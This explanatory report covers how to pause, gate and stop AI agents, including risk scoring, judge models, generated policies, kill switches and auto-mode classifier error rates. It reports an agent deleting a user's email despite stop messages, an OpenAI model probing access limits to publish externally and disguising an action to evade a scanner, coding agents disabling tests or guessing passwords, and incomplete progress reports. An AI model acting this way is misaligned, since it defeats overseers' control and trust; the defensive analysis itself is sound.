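The raw score is 3.9 out of 6, or 65 out of 100. Under Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample thresholds, the system approves an action automatically if it scores below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and sends the action to a human above 60. The Harrow payment would therefore go to the clerk.

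Scoring can combine several moderate warning signs, none of which would trigger a rule alone. It can also show the reviewer which dimensions contributed most. In AURA's example, a web agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted site for an unverified user. The action scores 58 out of 100, with consent as the highest-scoring dimension. The agent pauses, asks the user to confirm which email address to use, and verifies the user's identity before submitting the form.

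Averaging can hide a serious problem. Suppose the wholesaler adds two more dimensions to the Harrow calculation, fairness and transparency, each with an importance of 1 and an average score of 0.1. The payment is as dangerous as before, but its raw score is now 4.1 out of 8, or 51 out of 100, so it no longer goes automatically to a human.

AURA's suggested weights make this worse. Satta Chiris and Mishra's example gives 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those of the field and 10% to risks specific to the action. An action with the maximum score on every action-specific risk and zero elsewhere would score 10 out of 100, and the sample thresholds would approve it. AURA also measures how concentrated the risk is, which in this case would be 60 out of 100, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when the score is low but the concentration is high. But the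 sample thresholds use only the score, so a developer who copied them would miss the warning. A simpler protection is to pause whenever any critical dimension exceeds its own limit, whatever the average.

In AURA, the individual scores come from a language model, a human or a memory of similar past actions. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models can respond differently to requests that mean the same thing, and conclude that models alone can't provide reliable risk evaluation in most contexts. Reusing past scores improves consistency and saves time, but a similarity search may rate two Harrow payments as almost identical when they differ only in the account number. AURA is supposed to find what differs between near matches and score that part again, so the protection depends on it detecting the different account number.

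A score of 65 is an index value, not a 65% chance of harm. The wholesaler would have to compare scores with what later happened before using them as probabilities. The sign-up example shows how AURA works but doesn't test whether its scores are accurate.

### A second model as judge

A second model can read the proposed action along with the history of the run and decide whether it needs approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system whose agents browse the web, write code and open files, includes a prompt for such a judge. The judge must decide whether the action is irreversible, harmful or impactful. The prompt's examples include submitting a form or making a purchase, which need approval, and an ordinary search, which does not. The judge answers only "YES" or "NO" and must require approval when unsure. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a second model as a judge.

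This method can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A judge could notice that an email from "Harrow" has an odd tone, comes from a slightly misspelled address and presses for same-day payment. Writing rules for every variation of such an email would be impractical.

But the judge reads the same history as the agent, so the fraudster's email may mislead both, especially if they use the same model. A bare yes or no also gives the clerk no reason for the pause and the wholesaler no threshold to adjust.

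A judge is less exposed to attack when it answers narrower questions. In *Sapien*, a judge receives only the values it needs for a specific yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular document. Code separately restricts which tools the agent may use, in what order and with what arguments. If an attacker fools the judge, the agent can pass that check, but the other restrictions still apply. For the wholesaler, this suggests using a judge to add pauses but never to remove one that a rule requires.

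### Policies written for each task

Rules written in advance have to cover every task an agent might receive. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's approach, a language model instead writes a policy for each task, and ordinary code enforces it.

The policy generator receives the user's request, tool documentation and other information that the developer trusts. It does not receive the content of incoming emails, so a malicious email can't change the policy. When Alice asked her agent to answer urgent work emails, the generated policy allowed it to send messages only from her account, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject. The policy forbade all deletion. Each restriction came with a short written reason that a person could check.

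Keeping the generator away from untrusted data also limits which actions it can plan for. If a user says "follow the instructions in my manager's email", the generator can't determine in advance which actions the email will require. Tsai and Bagdasarian also note that their policies check one action at a time, so an agent could flood someone's inbox with individually harmless messages.

Sapien, a successor from an overlapping team, adds memory of earlier steps in the run. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", its policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, then pay only Acme, and only an amount it found in the invoices. When a task depends on something the agent hasn't read yet, such as a to-do list, Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list. Sapien treats the list as part of the user's request, so anyone who can edit the list can also influence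 the policy.

The Sapien team tested it on two benchmarks with four recent models. They assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is stricter than planting a malicious message and seeing whether the agent obeys it, because the model's own resistance doesn't count.

| Measure | Simple list of allowed tools for each task | Sapien |
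|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked on AgentDojo (short tasks, four models) | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Attacks blocked on all of Toolathlon (longer tasks, one model) | 32% | 65% |

The gap is larger on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs, so a list of tools offers little protection. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed only one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents did. Sapien also made agents slower, with the average Toolathlon task taking 679 seconds, compared with 548 seconds without any policy.

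Most of the attacks that got through depended on the meaning of text, which fixed checks can't judge. A few succeeded because a policy was too loose. One policy specified which payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient, which is almost exactly the gap the Harrow fraudster needs.

*Environment Steering* (2026) reports similar limits in another system that generates policies. The policies could be too strict, too permissive, irrelevant or missing, even though the researchers curated the generator's examples by hand. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) instead proposes preparing policies for different user intentions during development. Developers can then inspect the policies before anyone uses them, but they have to anticipate the intentions.

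Overly strict policies are a good argument for pausing instead of refusing. Sapien returns each refusal to the agent and never asks the user. On Toolathlon, the agent recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls led to an allowed call, mostly because the task could not be done without the blocked action. In such cases, a person could have corrected the policy.

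Sapien doesn't decide whether a legitimate action needs confirmation. A large transfer, for example, is within the policy if the user asked for it. The Sapien team says that a company wanting confirmation for such actions should add a separate policy after Sapien's check, because the need for confirmation depends on how reversible the action is and how much risk the user will accept.

### When is a pause worth its cost?

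That separate policy can be a simple calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the full cost of a pause.

Without a pause, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a pause, the wholesaler pays *c* and still suffers the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*. The pause is cheaper when

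*r* × *p* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the expected loss that the pause prevents. It accounts for the reviewer's mistakes, which the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does not. That rule also requires a pause for every irreversible action, whereas here irreversibility matters because it increases *L*.

The cost *c* should include the clerk's time, the delay and the good payments that she wrongly rejects. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies agents that can either search for missing information or ask a human, also counts a fee for the answer and a cost for each period of waiting. It finds that an agent should search until it has failed a certain number of times and then ask. Likewise, if a quick automatic lookup can show that an account belongs to the supplier, it may be worth having the harness try it before interrupting the clerk.

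Suppose the wholesaler owes €9,400 to a supplier in Rotterdam, the clerk catches 70% of harmful payments, and a pause costs €6. These numbers and the probabilities below are invented.

| Account | Chance of harm *p* | Loss the pause should prevent | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, unchanged for years | 0.0005 | 0.7 × 0.0005 × €9,400 = €3.29 | Proceed |
| Bank details newly changed | 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.03 × €9,400 = €197.40 | Pause |

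The amount, tool and supplier are the same in both rows, so the difference in context alone changes the value of the pause by a factor of 60.

The decision to pause for newly changed details is more secure than the decision not to pause for the familiar account. A pause breaks even when the probability of harm is about 0.0009, or roughly 1 in 1,100. The estimate for newly changed details is about 33 times that, so the wholesaler could be badly wrong about it and still be right to pause. The estimate for the familiar account is much closer to the break-even point. If the true chance of harm were 0.001 instead of 0.0005, the pause would be worth €6.58 and the decision would change.

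Such small probabilities are hard to estimate. The wholesaler handles about 4,800 invoices a year, so even if every one had a 0.0005 chance of harm, it would expect only two or three harmful payments. It would need years of records to tell 0.0005 from 0.001. For payments near the threshold, it may be better to pause on a random sample and see what the clerk finds.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives nearly the same rule. In its simplest case, a company should review every action if the expected harm from one unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise review none. This is the rule above when the reviewer catches everything.

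### Small actions that add up

If the wholesaler allows any payment up to €2,000 without approval, an agent can send €9,500 to the same account in five payments of €1,900.

The calculation in the previous section has the same weakness if the harness applies it to each payment separately. With a chance of harm of 0.004, a single payment of €9,500 gives 0.7 × 0.004 × €9,500 = €26.60, which is above the €6 cost of a pause. If the same amount is split into five equal payments, each gives €5.32, so all five proceed without a pause.

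The harness should evaluate the running total of payments. If the €2,000 limit applies to everything the agent pays to one account within 30 days, the first payment of €1,900 goes through, but the agent pauses at the second because it would bring the total to €3,800. The harness should add up payments by account number, since a fraudster can invoice under several names. A second limit on the total paid to all recently added accounts would catch someone who spreads the money across several of them.

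The total also has to persist after a run ends. Sapien can restrict the number and order of actions within a task, but each of its policies covers only one task, so five separate requests could produce five payments, each allowed by its own policy. The wholesaler should keep the total in the payment system, where it covers every run and sub-agent.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nested limits for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. Network restrictions, call rate limits and an overall budget each contain the damage if another check fails. These limits work without identifying the harmful action, so they still help when the risk evaluation is wrong. But a tight budget also stops legitimate work, for example in December, when the wholesaler pays twice its usual number of invoices.

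### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a probability, and sometimes there is no sensible basis for estimating one. For example, the agent may be using a new tool, or an attacker may be adapting to the controls. With the numbers above, a payment to a familiar account triggers a pause only when it reaches about €17,100. A fraudster who made a payment look familiar could take any smaller amount, because the rule would use the 0.0005 estimated from ordinary payments, which doesn't apply to disguised ones. When *p* is uncertain, the wholesaler should use the highest plausible value and also keep a fixed limit on the amount.

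Errors can also spread. An incorrect change to a supplier's record sends every later payment to the wrong account, so its *L* should include all of those payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In one example, the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, so the simple rule would review nothing. Once errors spread, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

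Averages are a poor guide to catastrophic losses. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of costing the wholesaler €5 million and bankrupting it. Under the rule, a pause is worth only 0.7 × 0.000001 × €5,000,000 = €3.50, so the action proceeds. But a company that can't survive a loss has good reason to pay more than the loss's average cost to avoid it.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) handles this with two tests. An agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the probability of a serious loss is below a fixed limit. If the wholesaler set that limit at one in ten million for losses that would bankrupt it, the agent would pause before the action above, however low the expected loss. The second test still requires an estimate of a tiny probability, which is even harder to check than the 0.0005 for a familiar account.

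The company can't reasonably put a price on some harms. If an agent leaks an employee's medical records or wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the person harmed bears much of the loss, while the company that chooses the threshold bears the delays from pausing. The company therefore has an incentive to set *L* too low. For actions like these, a checkpoint that always pauses the agent is safer than one that depends on a calculation.

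## How is a running agent stopped?

A run ends either because it meets a preset condition or because a person or a monitoring system orders it to stop. The wholesaler needs preset conditions for problems it can foresee, such as a bank connection that stays down all night, and ordered stops for everything else. Ordered stops often come after the agent has done part of the work.

### Stop conditions set in advance

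Most runs end when the model judges that the task is complete, so this stopping condition is only as reliable as that judgement. The harness can check it, for example by comparing the invoices due with the payments the bank has confirmed.

The harness also ends a run that exceeds its budget of steps, time or money, and choosing the limit is hard. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 80 steps, and 98.5% of runs with no fault or only a temporary one finished within that limit. The wholesaler could set its limit just above its longest normal run. But a limit that high also gives a stuck agent plenty of time to keep trying.

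Stopping an agent after repeated failures can end a stuck run sooner. The number of failures needed to distinguish a lasting fault from a temporary one depends on the error. Chen and colleagues required three refused connections in a row before they treated the loss of an agent's working environment as lasting, because the temporary version cleared after two. For a read-only disk, one explicit error was enough. At the wholesaler, the agent should retry a failed connection a few times but should not retry after "account closed".

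Counting identical requests is a poor way to detect failure. When agents lost their working environment early, 79.3% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was just as stuck, but only 5.9% of its later calls were exact repeats. A harness that counts errors of the same kind would detect both failures.

The last condition is a forbidden state, which should never occur in a normal run. For the invoice agent, this might be an attempt to open the payroll folder. Ending the run gives someone a chance to find out why the agent tried to open it. If the harness only blocked the attempt, the agent would continue and might look for another way in.

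### What coding agents do when a task is blocked

Ideally, an agent that couldn't finish would notice and stop well before it reached a limit. Chen and colleagues tested whether coding agents do this. They took 102 solvable software repair tasks and added faults to the environment, such as making the source files read-only. Some faults were temporary, and some prevented only the final tests. Six kinds, which the researchers call persistent barriers, needed outside help. They collected 19,371 runs from eight models.

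For each persistent barrier, the researchers defined the evidence from which an agent should conclude that it needs help. If the files belong to another user, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused, and must also have either seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. A program then found the step at which each run met this standard. That step is a reasonable point to ask for help, although meeting the standard doesn't prove that a repair is impossible.

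Agents nearly always found the evidence but often continued anyway. They met the standard in 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls, and 33.5% of the runs used all 80 steps. Haiku 4.5 hit a limit in 90.4% of these runs and Kimi K2.5 in 87.1%, while the two GPT-5.6 models never did.

About 3.8% of the runs also included an unsafe request, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, and every such request came after the agent had the evidence. For a payment agent, this is a good reason to end stuck runs early.

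The agents could already end a run by reporting that they had not verified their work. The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a human, along with instructions for using it:

| Runs with a persistent barrier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |
| Average tool calls after the evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |

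These figures cover only pairs of runs in which the agent found the evidence both times, which is why the first differs slightly from the 33.5% above. By calling the tool, the agent ended the run rather than pausing it.

The tool had a small drawback. In ten runs, agents handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had kept trying. The tool also made little difference for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which used it in only 19.7% of runs with a persistent barrier.

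For that model, the researchers added a monitor to the harness that detected patterns of errors and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, this raised the share of runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the fault, and the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. More than half of the runs still didn't ask for help, so a company that needs a dependable stop should have the harness end the run.

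### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that she had struggled to stop OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini, from deleting her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting them.

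Willison (2026) describes the screenshots Yue posted. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended every process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. All of this rests on Yue's own account. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents the events as reported and describes the deletions only as attempted.

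According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during *compaction*. When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave things out. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered the compaction. The requirement to ask first existed only as text in the conversation, so nothing enforced it once the text was gone.

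OpenClaw had a stop command that would have aborted the run if she had sent the word "stop" on its own, but PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* points out that the director never did. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) had added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that trigger an abort.

OpenClaw treats a stop phrase as a command only when it is the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list of stop phrases in *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. By default, OpenClaw passes any other message sent during a run to the model as guidance, which takes effect only when the harness next queries the model. A frightened user may therefore not realize that "stop" and "stop deleting my email" are handled differently.

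### What a complete stop must reach

An approval step catches only the actions that someone thought to include, so a company also needs a way to stop everything. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* accordingly lists an "Agent Kill Switch" separately from approval gates, sandboxes and rate limits. For the invoice agent, a complete stop has seven parts:

| What must stop | What can happen if the stop misses it | What to do |
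|---|---|---|
| Model loop | The model requests more payments | End the harness process |
| Queued tool calls | Payments already requested still go out | Empty the queue and cancel open approval requests |
| Calls in progress | The bank completes a payment that nobody is tracking | Cancel it if the bank allows, and otherwise check its outcome |
| Sub-agents | A sub-agent keeps paying its own batch | End every run that the main run started |
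| Scheduled jobs | Monday's job starts the agent again | Disable the schedule |
| Credentials | A process that the stop missed can still pay | Revoke the agent's access to the bank |
| Automatic restarts | Server software mistakes the stop for a crash and restarts the agent | Disable the restart, or have the agent check a "disabled" setting when it starts |

OpenClaw's `/stop` command can leave some processes running. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, it aborts the current run, clears queued follow-ups and stops sub-agents. Background processes need a separate command, which the documentation advises users to ask the agent to run, so this part of the stop depends on the agent they are trying to stop. `/stop` also leaves OpenClaw's main process, the Gateway, running. All Things How, a how-to site, warns that people confuse `/stop` with the command that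 ends the Gateway.

A chat message to the model is the weakest kind of stop. The model has to receive it, interpret it as an order and obey it, and it can't read anything while a tool call is running. A fixed command that the harness recognises works without relying on the model's judgement, but only if the harness is responding.

Ending the process is stronger because the loop can't continue once the process is gone. But it doesn't recall a payment that has already reached the bank or affect a sub-agent on another server. Revoking access covers even processes nobody knew about, since the bank will refuse their requests too.

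When money is leaving the account, the wholesaler should therefore revoke access first and look for processes afterwards. This works well only if the agent has its own credential. If payroll software shares it, the clerk may hesitate to revoke it for fear of stopping payroll. The wholesaler should also ask the bank how quickly a revocation takes effect, because some systems accept existing access tokens until they expire.

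### Stopping the invoice agent after three of five payments

One Friday the agent is working through five invoices. The clerk notices that it has just paid an invoice the wholesaler settled the week before, and she orders a stop. By the time the stop takes effect, the agent has sent three payments.

| Payment | State when the run ends | What the wholesaler can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. £2,150 | Paid correctly | Leave it alone |
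| 2. £3,600 | Paid for the second time | Ask the supplier for a refund or a credit |
| 3. £1,280 | Sent to the bank, but the harness ended before it received a reply | Check with the bank before doing anything else |
| 4. £4,900 | Approved and waiting in the queue | Cancel the call and the approval |
| 5. £760 | Not yet requested, but the agent has saved a pending change to the supplier's address | Discard the change or review it |

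Only the work on payments 4 and 5 can be fully undone. The £3,600 has gone, and getting it back depends on the supplier's cooperation. Payment 3 needs the most care, because the clerk can't tell from the wholesaler's own log whether it went through. If she assumes it failed and sends it again, she may pay the supplier twice. She needs her own login to check, since she has just revoked the agent's.

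She shouldn't rely on the agent's summary of what it did. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents that asked for help nearly always described the obstacle fully, but 35.7% of their reports gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was one of the eight models in the experiment, though it couldn't see which model had written each report. The bank's records and the harness's log are better sources for a list of completed payments.

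Anyone who works with the agent should be able to stop it, because a mistaken stop does little more than delay a few payments. The finance manager should decide whether to restart it. She needs to know the state of all five payments, why the agent paid an invoice twice, and whether the fix prevents the same error on a test copy. Neither the agent nor the server's restart software should be able to restart the agent without her approval.

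The agent should then start a new run instead of resuming the old one, whose saved conversation may still contain the mistake. The harness should give the new run only the unpaid invoices. If payment 3 has to be sent again, it should carry its original identifier to protect against a double payment.

### Stopping a whole deployment

Ending one run is not enough if the fault lies in the model or its setup, because the next run will have the same fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model from internal use altogether. The model could work alone for very long periods, and during a limited internal trial it did things that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught.

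In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions on its external access, then published the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, so stopping the agent could not make the information private again.

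In another case, an automatic scanner blocked one of the model's actions, and the model disguised the action to get past it. OpenAI concluded that it had to judge the whole sequence of actions as well as each step.

OpenAI paused the deployment and made several changes before restoring limited access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, when its models had been more likely to forget them. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Because the user is waiting for the result, they may be too willing to continue.

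OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no figures, and the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. In one of the misses, the model tried to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. A company with other work running on that machine might consider this more serious than OpenAI did.

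OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is a short period, and the claim covers only this deployment. Chen and colleagues cite another OpenAI case from the same summer, involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents reached beyond their deployment environment.

The wholesaler could restore its agent in a similar way. It could replay the duplicate invoice on a test copy, then let the agent handle a few suppliers with a pause before every payment. It would remove those extra pauses only after some weeks without errors.

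### Rehearsing a stop

Yue had tested her agent's task for weeks, but when she needed to stop the agent, she didn't use the command that would have worked. Rehearsing the stop would probably have revealed the problem without doing any harm. A rehearsal should use the device people are likely to have with them when something goes wrong, and a realistic amount of data, because faults like compaction may not appear in a small test.

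The wholesaler could load a few hundred dummy invoices into a test copy of its payment system, start the agent and a sub-agent, and have the clerk order a stop from her phone. Someone then checks each row of the seven-part table, including whether the queue has emptied and whether the bank's test system rejects the old credential. The agent should still be off after the server restarts and after the next scheduled job was due to run.

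The rehearsal should also measure how many payments go out after the order to stop. An agent that pays a supplier every ten seconds would make 18 payments in the three minutes that Yue spent typing messages. If the wholesaler can't stop the agent faster, it can limit the number of payments per minute.

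## How accurate are automatic risk evaluations?

An automatic evaluator can let a harmful action through (a *miss*) or flag a harmless one (a *false alarm*). Making the evaluator stricter usually reduces misses but adds false alarms.

The wholesaler will notice every false alarm, because each one makes the clerk review a payment that turns out to be fine. It may learn of a miss only weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. A company that adjusts its evaluator in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too lenient.

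### Why most pauses concern harmless actions

As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The evaluator flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |

Only 9 of the 209 pauses, about 4%, concern harmful actions. The evaluator is fairly good, but there are 999 harmless actions for each harmful one, so even a small error rate on them produces most of the pauses. In general, the share of pauses that concern harmful actions is

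*h* × *d* / (*h* × *d* + (1 − *h*) × *f*)

where *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the evaluator flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags.

Catching all 10 harmful actions would raise the share of flagged actions that are harmful from 4% to only about 5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%. Using the same evaluator on a riskier group of actions, with 100 harmful ones in 10,000, would also raise it to 31%. The wholesaler could create such a group with a simple rule, such as evaluating only payments to recently changed accounts, but the evaluator would then miss any harmful actions outside that group.

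Pausing can be worthwhile even when only 4% of pauses concern harmful actions. At €6 each, 209 pauses cost €1,254. If each harmful action would cause a loss of €9,400 and the clerk catches 70% of those she sees, the pauses prevent about €59,000 of losses. The weakest assumption is the 70% catch rate, which may not hold when about 22 of every 23 requests are harmless.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

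Anthropic has published the design and error rates of one such evaluator, Claude Code's auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November, which means many people now rely on it without having chosen it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three routes for a tool call:

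1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because the developer can review them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and starting a sub-agent.

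The first two routes keep many harmless actions away from the classifier, which works in two stages. First, it gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside, disabling logs or skipping a review. After checking these rules and a short list of exceptions, the classifier assesses whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised, so "clean up my branches" does not permit the agent to delete a batch of branches it selected itself.

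The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes tool results, where hostile text is most likely to appear. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

Removing this material also removes evidence the classifier could use. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. At the wholesaler, a classifier like this would receive the payment to Harrow's new account but not the fraudster's email. This would prevent the email from misleading the classifier, but it would also leave the classifier unable to detect a misspelled sender address.

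When Anthropic gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users wanted. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Delegation needs its own check because a sub-agent receives its task from the main agent, and the classifier watching the sub-agent would treat that task as the user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the sub-agent starts. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions at the end, but only issues a warning if it finds a problem.

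When the classifier flags an action, Claude Code blocks it and tells the agent why, so the agent can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses to ask a person. If nobody is there, it ends the run.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic's published error rates come from tests with quite different kinds of action:

| Test | Kind of action | Misses | False alarms |
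|---|---|---|---|
| March: 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Real use | – | 0.4% |
| March: 52 actions that went beyond what employees wanted | Real use | 17% | – |
| March: 1,000 attempts to leak data | Synthetic | 5.7% | – |
| August: dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | Staged | 11% | – |
| August: attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Synthetic | 7% | – |

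The March results show a trade-off between false alarms and misses. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the first stage alone would cause about 849 false alarms, and about 1% of the actions it blocked would be harmful. Both stages together would cause about 40 false alarms, and 17% of the blocked actions would be harmful.

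The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so the results may be worse on new ones.

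In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

An outside stress test found much higher error rates than Anthropic reported. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, which used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios with Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the 111 actions that were within it. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among actions the classifier was supposed to evaluate. These results suggest that auto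 mode is weak when it is unclear what the user authorised. They don't refute Anthropic's figures, because the scenarios were harder than ordinary work and BestHub's article is a secondary account.

Auto mode had poor error rates in that test, but more than half of its blocks were correct because 56% of the actions were harmful. If only 10 in 10,000 had been harmful, about one block in 1,000 would have been correct. So a company can't use the share of correct blocks in a benchmark to predict the share for its own agent.

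By August, Anthropic had expanded the classifier's input to include the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether code is going to a public or private destination. Anthropic also created a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier is meant never to approve.

Apollo Research then retested auto mode with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but now missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no new false-alarm rate with these results, so it is unclear whether the revised classifier blocks more ordinary work.

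Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is encouraging, but auto mode was still optional, and its users may have had different tasks or habits. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, so neither is a miss rate.

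The error rates also depend on the classifier model. Anthropic's March version of auto mode used Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, while *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna. A company that changes the model should measure the error rates again.

### What happens after a refusal

An evaluator can correctly flag an action and still fail to prevent harm, because the agent may do something equally harmful on its next attempt. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured this effect by running agents in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and in a simulated airline booking system. A second model scored the risk of each proposed action, and a gate blocked any action that scored too high. A *stopping gate* then ended the run, while a *retry gate* let the agent try again.

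In the sandbox, harm meant breaking a rule, such as using the network or changing files outside the permitted folders. In the airline system, it meant changing a booking against the airline's policy. The table shows the share of runs with harm:

| Setting | No gate | Stopping gate | Retry gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, lenient threshold | 34.5% | 24.5% (estimated from logs) | 28.8% |
| Sandbox, strict threshold | 34.5% | 10.0% (estimated from logs) | 16.5% |
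| Airline bookings | 51.2% | 46.2% | 49.8% |

The retry gates reduced harm in every row, but by less than the stopping gates. In the airline system, the stopping gate reduced harm by 5.0 percentage points and the retry gate by only 1.4. A company that counted every refusal as harm prevented would overestimate how well its retry gate works. The difference varies, and with a weaker agent in the sandbox, 3.0% of runs involved harm under either kind of gate.

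Retrying helped the agent complete at least 39% of its tasks under the strict threshold in the sandbox, compared with the roughly 33% it would have completed if each refusal had ended the run. For the invoice agent, it would make sense to allow a retry after a failed address update but to pause after a refused payment.

The strict gate refused at least one action in 41% of runs, and the lenient gate did so in 14%. Each gate interrupted between two and three runs for every harmful run it prevented. This ratio looks good because a third of the runs without a gate involved harm. The wholesaler's agent would cause harm far more rarely, so the same gate would interrupt many more runs for every harmful run it prevented.

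Zhao and colleagues also found that telling the agent about a stopping gate changed how it behaved. The gate ended 45% of runs when the prompt announced it and 38% when it didn't, although the amount of harm was the same. A company should therefore test the gate with the prompt it will use in practice.

The timing of harm matters too, because stopping an agent can't prevent harm that has already happened. Zhao and colleagues used one log of 300 runs to show with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would leave harm in at most 6.4% of runs. Without a record of the step at which harm occurred, they could show only that at most 15.9% of runs would involve harm. All these results come from simulations with agents that were not trying to evade oversight.

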